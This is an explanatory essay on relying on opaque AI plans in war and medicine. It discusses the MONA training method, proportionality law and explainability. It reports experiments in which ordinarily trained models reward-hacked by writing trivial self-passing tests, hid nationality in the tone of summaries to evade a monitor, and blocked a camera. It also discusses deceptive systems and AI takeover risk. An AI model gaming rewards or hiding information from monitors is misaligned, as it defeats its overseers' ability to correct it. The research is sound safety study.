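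The refusal rule might not protect her either. A deceptive system that knew she followed the rule would have a reason to choose a strategy with a simple and convincing explanation. The rule does make deceit harder, because every harmful plan then needs a good cover story. But if a system may have hidden aims, that is a reason to distrust all its important plans, including the ones that seem easy to understand.

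### Goals that people specify badly

A plan can also go wrong because the system faithfully pursues a goal that its users described badly. AlphaGo gave up territory for a slightly safer win because it ignored the margin of victory, and this involved no deception.

Suppose AlphaGo's owners had bet money on every point of the margin. One plan gives a 90% chance of winning by one point, and another gives an 89% chance of winning by 30. With either plan, a defeat would be by ten points. On average, the first plan loses 0.1 points and the second gains 25.6. AlphaGo would choose the first because its goal was to maximize its chance of winning, even though the second would be better for its owners.

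A general could make the same mistake by asking only for the highest chance of victory. The system might then recommend a plan that has a 90% chance and loses 20,000 lives over one that has an 89% chance and loses 500. She can discover this fairly easily by asking for the expected casualties, since the system has no reason to hide them. She can also see it in the system's record, because earlier victories will have been needlessly bloody. But if the system is deceiving her, its answers may be false and its record may look perfect.

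Training an AI system on a badly specified goal can produce something like deceit. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. The system may earn a high reward in a way that the developers would not want if they understood it, which is called reward hacking. If hiding something earns more reward, the system may learn to hide it, even though nobody intended this.

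Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) relate this to move 37 in *MONA*. They argue that the move was good because the rules of Go specify the reward perfectly. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands may score well only because it has reached a situation where the reward is misleading, and people can't count on noticing this.

### How MONA works

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a Google DeepMind training method meant to stop a system from learning harmful multi-step plans, even if nobody could recognise those plans as harmful.

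In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. In a situation sᵢ, training favours the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The sum continues to the end of the task. A system trained this way can learn to do something that earns nothing now because it leads to a large reward later, even if no person sees the connection.

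MONA removes the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval of an overseer, a person or program that judges how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a training exercise gives a system 100 points for capturing the bridge in Simpson's example. Sending the tank captures the bridge 90% of the time, and sending infantry captures it 60% of the time. If later rewards count in full, sending the tank is worth an average of 90 points under ordinary training and sending infantry is worth 60, so the system learns to send the tank. Suppose the overseer believes what officers learn about tanks in towns, and gives 20 points of approval for sending the tank and 60 for sending infantry. Under MONA, the system then learns to send infantry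 and misses the better plan.

The same feature can stop the system from learning to cheat. Suppose pictures from a drone determine whether the bridge counts as captured, and the system can fly the drone to a spot where smoke hides the defenders. Ordinary training rewards this because the system gets the 100 points. An overseer who can't see how moving the drone would help capture the bridge doesn't approve the move, so MONA doesn't teach it. This works even if she suspects nothing, which is MONA's main advantage over methods that require people to notice bad behaviour.

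MONA in effect applies the refusal rule during training. A commander whose system was trained this way would have few plans to refuse, because the system should rarely propose one with no foreseeable merit.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the two tasks with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

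In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate tests of correctness.

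In another task, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only its rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that the rewarded answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income and expenses gave that answer only 70% of the time. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points.

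The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored well above that, with almost no penalties from the monitor. This model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but for an English teacher with the same finances it emphasised how little she had left. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

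The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly. The experiment still shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code that a monitor misses.

In the remaining task, a simple program had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The program could earn twice the reward if it blocked the camera with a box and pushed in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from DeepMind's released data for a version with a neural network. With ordinary training, the program cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA,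 it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

MONA had an unusually good overseer in this task, because the researchers had already calculated the best honest solution and used it to generate the approval. The result shows what MONA can do when the overseer knows the right answer. In the simpler version of the task, the approach still worked with much less accurate approval, but the researchers had to train the AI on outcomes several steps ahead, which brings back some of the danger.

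Another MONA experiment started with a program that always cheated. Training removed the habit, which suggests that MONA can remove a trick a system has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one. But this trick was on a small grid, and removing it does not show that MONA could remove a hidden aim from a system that understands it is being trained.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA system will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. In the programming and loan tasks, much of the extra reward came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. In Go, the reward correctly measured success, and they think MONA would have made move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time because the risks were still limited and monitoring would probably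 catch most problems.

If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, a system trained with MONA provably does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it tries actions that the expert would not have thought of, and training keeps the ones that look best to her. This relies on good actions being easier to recognise than to invent, so it fails where she can't recognise them.

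Developers can allow more ambitious plans by changing how the overseer decides what to approve. The safest overseer approves only actions that would help her carry out her own plan. A more permissive one approves any action whose use she can see. She could also consult a prediction market, but its traders would bet on what will earn reward, whether or not anyone wants the outcome. In the loan task, they might spot the hidden code and bet on a high score.

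The problem returns when approval depends on real results. In another test on the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model read the summaries and based approval on the copy's decisions. The model in training learned to sway the copy with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with programs trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to honest behaviour or cheating. In the best run the system never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiment, so the poor result may come from too little training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because a system that can rarely finish the task has little opportunity to cheat. This work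 does not yet show whether a realistic overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

MONA also does not prevent harm that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that contained the expected answers to its tests. A system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action she is judging, and a single speech or memo may be enough to do that. So MONA is probably least helpful for political strategies, where persuasion is part of the plan. A system trained with MONA may also still pursue aims it acquired in some other way.

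### Dependence on AI plans

Even a trustworthy system can weaken people's control over time. Pfaff warns that officers who follow its plans for years get less practice at making their own. Eventually they may be unable to refuse a bad plan because they have no better one.

This can happen even if every decision to defer is sensible. Suppose success gains 100 points, failure loses 50, and the officers' own plan is worth 30. Plans from a system that works 60% of the time are worth 40 points on average, so the officers gain ten by following it. If they lose so much skill that their own plan is worth nothing, the success rate the system needs to match it falls from 53% to 33%. They should then follow a system whose success rate is between those figures, though they would once have been right to reject it.

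Whether deferring to the system is a mistake depends on how often they will have to manage without it. If they keep up their skills by always using their own plans, they get 30 points each time. If they defer, they get 40 when they can use the system and nothing when they can't. Deferring is better on average if they need their own plans in fewer than a quarter of operations. But the average is misleading if the enemy disables the system before the decisive battle, or if the system acts on a hidden aim during it.

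People can also lose the practical ability to refuse an AI's plans. An army that relies on them may cut its planning staff and promote officers who follow the system. Its allies may begin to plan their own movements around the system's schedules. A commander would still have the legal right to say no, but refusing would disrupt everyone else, and she would have to explain why she knew better than a system with a good record.

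The refusal rule only partly prevents this. Officers who study each plan until they understand it keep more of their judgment than officers who approve plans blindly. But they may still stop making plans themselves if the system keeps giving them good ones that they can understand. An army could protect these skills more directly by switching the system off without warning during exercises. It could also slip bad plans into training to see whether officers reject them.

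### Losing control to a rival

One reply is that a country can also lose control by being defeated. Officers who keep their skills and authority will have little use for them if an enemy with better plans conquers their country.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about AI developers, although he does not favor opaque plans. In a MIRI essay, he argues that if DeepMind discovered its system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world two years later anyway. In his view, refusal is not enough because it prevents one disaster without stopping another developer from causing the next.

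This depends on how close the rivals are. thezvi finds it plausible that other groups would catch up within two years but is far from confident. The leader might have a more skilled team or an insight that nobody else publishes or steals, and competitors sometimes overlook an available idea for a long time. A country with a long lead could refuse opaque plans without falling behind while it looked for better ways to check them.

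When the rival really is close, the choice depends on how bad losing control to the system would be compared with defeat. Suppose refusing to act on the system's plans leaves a 30% chance of defeat. Acting on them carries a 10% chance that the system is misaligned and takes control, and a 5% chance of defeat if it doesn't take control. If the two losses are equally bad, acting is better, because it reduces the total risk of loss to about 15%. But if losing control is more than about two and a half times as bad as defeat, refusing is better.

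Losing control to an AI system could easily be much worse than losing a war. West Germany and Japan were largely governing themselves again within ten years of their defeat in 1945, though some defeated states never recovered. Nobody has experience of taking power back from an AI system, and a system capable of seizing power might also be able to keep it.

The rival faces the same danger from its own systems. If those systems are misaligned, the rival's victory could leave both countries under a machine's control. This strengthens the case for acting by making defeat more frightening, but it also gives the rival a reason to hold back. An agreement to keep AI systems out of the most dangerous decisions would be in both sides' interest, if each could convince the other that the danger was real.

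## Responsibility for plans nobody can explain

Even if an AI planning system has no hidden aims and its plans usually work, a commander who follows one of its opaque plans puts people in danger for reasons she can't give them. The fifth premise of the argument against refusal includes the claim that this is acceptable. Critics can reply that people are owed reasons for the risks others impose on them, or that the law of war requires a judgment nobody can make about an opaque plan.

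### Danger moved from some soldiers to others

Simpson points out that almost any plan a human would not choose makes some soldiers safer and others less safe, perhaps without their knowing it.

Suppose an ordinary plan gives each of 100 soldiers a 5% chance of dying, so that five die on average. The AI's plan sends ten of them into a town in tanks, where each has a 20% chance of dying, and lowers the risk for the other 90 to 1%. On average, 2.9 soldiers die. Before anyone knows who will be in the tanks, each soldier should prefer the AI's plan, because it lowers his risk from 5% to 2.9%. Once the ten are chosen, they face four times the risk of the ordinary plan, and the commander can't tell them why the tanks have to go that way.

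She can still defend the policy of following the system because it saves lives overall and any of the soldiers could have drawn the dangerous job. But this defence assumes that the system hands out dangerous jobs fairly. It might have learned from old campaigns to give the worst jobs to conscripts or allied troops. The philosopher Scott Robbins objects to unexplained decisions in sensitive matters because nobody can rule out that they rest on inappropriate considerations. An army could find such a pattern by comparing casualties across many plans, but not by looking at one.

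Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, answers Robbins by arguing that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a decision is trustworthy, and that there can be other signs. People rightly leave their homes before a hurricane because of forecasts whose reasoning they can't follow. The soldiers' case is harder because people use a forecast to protect themselves, while carrying out the plan means sending ten soldiers towards the danger for the sake of the rest.

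### Who answers for a failed plan

Some philosophers worry that autonomous weapons will kill people without anyone being responsible. A common answer is to have a human approve each attack. Simpson argues that this doesn't guarantee that a human is responsible. He imagines a successor to the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The new gun must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the firing. She approves every shot without time to judge any of them. Simpson thinks blaming her for a mistake would be exploitative because it would let the military avoid blame for a situation it created.

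Simpson thinks an opaque plan has a similar effect on a commander, even if she has hours to decide. She can judge the plan only by the system's general reliability, and establishing that is mainly the job of the people who tested and approved the system. If she uses it as they instructed, in his view, she is not to blame when a plan fails. He extends this to plans she would have chosen anyway, and accepts that she would also lose the credit for victories. He expects a "post-heroic era" in which nobody admires generals as people admired Nelson or Napoleon.

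Simpson holds that some person or institution is always responsible, but may not deserve blame. Suppose the designers, the testers and the commander all do their jobs properly, and a plan still kills a family. If the expected good outweighed the risk to innocent people, a test he calls "wide proportionality", perhaps nobody did anything wrong. He calls this a blameworthiness gap. He also holds that armies may use autonomous weapons only if non-combatants face less risk than they would from an army without the weapons, and as little as the technology allows, so an army may not protect its own soldiers by endangering civilians. The same limit would presumably apply to AI plans.

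Blameworthiness gaps already exist in medicine, where a properly approved drug sometimes kills a patient without anyone being at fault. A more serious difficulty is that Simpson gives the responsibility to institutions that may not know enough to bear it. A drug regulator has trial results, but no procurement office can run a trial of military campaigns. If the office approves a planning system on weak evidence, it deserves blame for what follows. A commander who knows the evidence is weak can't excuse herself by pointing to the approval.

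Simpson's answer also works less well for the people at the top. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders who get AI advice on whether to start a war will mistake fluent language models for reasoning advisers and treat them as able to bear responsibility. That would let the leaders "off the moral hook". Simpson avoids this mistake because he assigns responsibility only to people and their institutions. But a president who starts a war on a system's advice can't pass the blame up to the institution that approved it, because she leads that institution.

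### An AI surgeon and unexplained drugs

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. Banning it would mean ten fewer cures in every hundred operations. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* also reports his argument that people can't explain how they recognise a handwritten number either. That comparison is weaker, since anyone can check the answer by looking at the number.

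In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why, and gave aspirin and lithium as examples. Theories about how the body works are often incomplete or wrong, so he thought that careful testing could matter more than an explanation.

A trial of heart drugs shows why he may be right. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. Many doctors therefore prescribed them, for a reason anyone could follow. In a placebo-controlled trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The refusal rule would have allowed these harmful drugs but forbidden lithium.

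*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison with drugs misguided because medicine lets only trained specialists use complex tools such as X-ray machines. This supports training the people who use AI systems, but it doesn't show that they must understand why each recommendation is right.

A better reply is that patients are owed reasons as well as a cure. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts London's point about medical outcomes, but adds that medicine is also a relationship between people, in which patients can ask about their treatment and get reasons. *Beyond the Black Box* gives the example of a brain surgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. She can cite the patient's age, the shape of the bulge and the chance that it will burst, and the family can dispute any of these. The family could not do this if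 an AI system gave only the advice.

Opacity can also lower the cure rate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a medical AI system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so a system they understand can do more good than a more accurate one that is opaque. Hinton's example leaves out this effect because it gives the final cure rates.

### Where the medical comparison fails

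Hinton's patient chooses her surgeon. Simpson would let patients give up better results for an explanation because they are deciding about their own treatment. He would not let commanders do the same, because professional soldiers agreed to follow dangerous orders when they joined. That reason applies to volunteers, but not to conscripts or the civilians in the town, who never gave such agreement. Doctors treat unconscious patients without consent, but they do so for the patients' benefit, while an attack rarely benefits the civilians it endangers.

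A closer medical parallel is a dispute over whether to stop treating a dying patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that such disputes often arise because families don't know the main reason for stopping, which may be that the treatment would fail or that the hospital is rationing it. Even if an opaque system predicted the patient's death more accurately than the doctors, the family might still not know the reason. Likewise, if an attack followed an opaque plan, nobody could tell the relatives of those killed whether the attack was necessary or merely convenient.

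Researchers would also have to measure Hinton's cure rates, and they would need about 200 patients per surgeon to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90%. A large hospital could treat that many patients in a few years, but an army could not collect that many cases.

Diseases also don't plan against the doctor, as an enemy does against a commander. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but over many patients, and hospitals can track the change.

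*Black-box assisted medical decisions* describes a use of opaque AI that avoids most of these problems. A doctor may use an AI diagnosis if she can confirm it independently once she has seen it, as a writer can confirm a correction from a spelling checker. This standard would allow a commander to act on the tank plan after scouts had found the town empty, but not when she can't check it.

### What the law of war requires a commander to know

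The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Its rule on proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States accepts this rule but has not ratified the protocol. Under the protocol, an attacker may target an object only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its loss would give a definite advantage. If several targets would give a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

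Suppose a system whose plans work 90% of the time has a plan for taking a bridge. One step is to bomb an electricity substation in a nearby town, which the staff expect will kill 12 civilians. They can estimate this from the size of the bomb, the buildings around the substation and the time of day, without knowing why the plan works. Estimating how many people will die when the town's hospital loses power is harder, but it requires knowledge of the town more than of the plan.

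The military advantage is harder to estimate. The 90% is the whole plan's chance of success. The bombing that causes the 12 deaths adds 60 percentage points if the plan would work 30% of the time without it, but only one point if the plan would work 89% of the time without it. The commander can't tell which is true from the system's record, which covers the plans it recommended but not versions with a step removed. She could ask the system or simulate both versions, but nobody has tested those estimates against real battles.

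In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that attackers should disregard advantages that are "hardly perceptible" or would appear only in the long term. Someone who favours opaque plans can reply that capturing a bridge is an easily perceptible advantage, even if nobody can see how the plan leads to it. Britain and several other countries also count the advantage from an attack as a whole, so a bombing that helps only in combination with other steps can be lawful, but someone still has to know that it does help.

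Whether the bombing is legal can depend on why the plan works. The substation may power the radar that protects the bridge, which would make it a lawful target. Or the blackout may drive frightened residents onto the roads, where they block the enemy's reinforcements. The protocol forbids attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and a substation that serves only homes is not a military target. The two plans could have the same steps and the same chance of success. A commander who doesn't know which plan she has may not intend to terrorise anyone, but she can't show that the target is lawful.

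So the law requires some understanding of every attack. Someone must be able to say what the target does for the enemy's forces and, if civilians may be hurt, what destroying it is likely to gain. This is less than the refusal rule requires, because nobody has to explain why the whole plan should win. These rules don't require an explanation for an odd fuel truck route or a strange hour for the advance if it isn't part of an attack.

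The protocol places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which is hard to reconcile with Simpson's view that the commander can do little but accept the plan. The commander can't leave the judgment to the office that bought the system. Courts may still find nobody guilty if the attack goes wrong. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the person who launched it knew that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. A commander who reasonably relied on a mistaken estimate probably didn't know this, although her country might owe compensation.

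Ignoring a machine can also be legally risky. In a 2003 case about the siege of Sarajevo, an international tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. If a system predicted civilian deaths much better than officers did, a commander who ignored its warning might fail that test.

### Rules on human oversight

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons, so it does not apply to a system that only recommends campaigns to a general. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply more widely and require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed. Someone could meet that standard without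 understanding why a particular plan should work.

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". This makes the law of war a more important limit on the American military's use of AI, since companies' own restrictions will count for less.

The European Union's AI Act goes into more detail. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse their recommendations. Even this doesn't amount to the refusal rule, because a doctor who knows when a system tends to fail, and who is free to reject its advice, may follow a recommendation she can't explain.

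Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. When the duties for high-risk systems take effect, hospitals using those systems will therefore have to meet a standard of oversight that the Act does not impose on armies. Armies must still obey the law of war, which regulates what they attack but has no general rule about how well officers must understand their software.

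### Whether soldiers need explanations

Both the ICRC and the US Department of Defense list explainability as a requirement for responsible military AI. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that they overrate it. He says explanations help engineers build a system and find out why it went wrong, but do much less for soldiers in battle. A short explanation leaves out the factors that matter, and soldiers have no time to read a long one. He cites a system that highlighted nearly the same parts of a photograph as evidence that it showed a husky and as evidence that it showed a flute.

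Wood would rather have soldiers who can predict what a system will do. He compares them to dog handlers. Wood can tell six kinds of sniffing apart in his own dog, Buddy, including the kind that means Buddy has found food and hopes to reach it first. Explaining the signs to a stranger doesn't help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. Wood fears that armies will treat explanations as a substitute for this familiarity and give systems to people who barely know them.

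Wood supports this with the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork and overconfidence in the ship's combat system, not opacity. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so the crew already had information that could have corrected them.

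Buddy's owner sees him sniff every day and soon finds out what he was after, but a commander gets no such practice with campaign plans. Familiarity with the system should help her more with its routine recommendations than with a plan unlike any it has proposed before, which is where she needs help. She also has to predict what the enemy will do, and she can't learn that from knowing the system well.

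An experiment with radiologists gives Wood's worry some support. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists who saw explanations overruled 50.8% of an AI system's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who saw only the predictions. The radiologists who saw explanations still did better overall, and they followed more of the correct predictions, 82.1% compared with 72.4%.

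If commanders reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, explanations would lead them to accept about 8.7 more good plans in every hundred, and about 0.7 more bad ones. This is an improvement unless accepting a bad plan is more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. In the earlier example where failure loses 1,000 points, accepting a bad plan is nearly 15 times as harmful, so explanations would make results worse. If failure loses only 50 points, the two mistakes are almost equally harmful, and explanations would clearly help.

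*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) calls for commanders to have more specific information than an explanation: which tasks the army has tested a system on, whether its data support its conclusions, and how its operators interpret its output. The paper favors a system that reports that unrest followed certain warning signs in 90% of past cases over one that reports a 90% chance of an uprising. An officer who sees the first message can ask whether those cases resemble hers. The title refers to King Croesus, who destroyed his own empire by going to war after an oracle told him that doing so would destroy a great empire.

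Probasco and colleagues, like Wood, rely heavily on trained people and recommend that armies qualify operators and certify units. They regard humans as the last line of defence for obeying the law of war. They also cite a report on Israeli targeting systems which suggests how weak that defence can become. Staff supervised the systems closely before October 2023, but afterwards, according to a source in the report, they stopped going through the targets one by one.

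In a later article, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) acknowledges that reliability in hitting targets is not enough. A system might find and destroy enemy vehicles almost every time without accounting for nearby civilians, and a system that strikes less often because it holds back near civilians could be more ethical. An army could test for this without needing the system to explain its plans, by giving it the same problem twice, the second time with a school beside the target, and seeing whether the plan changes.
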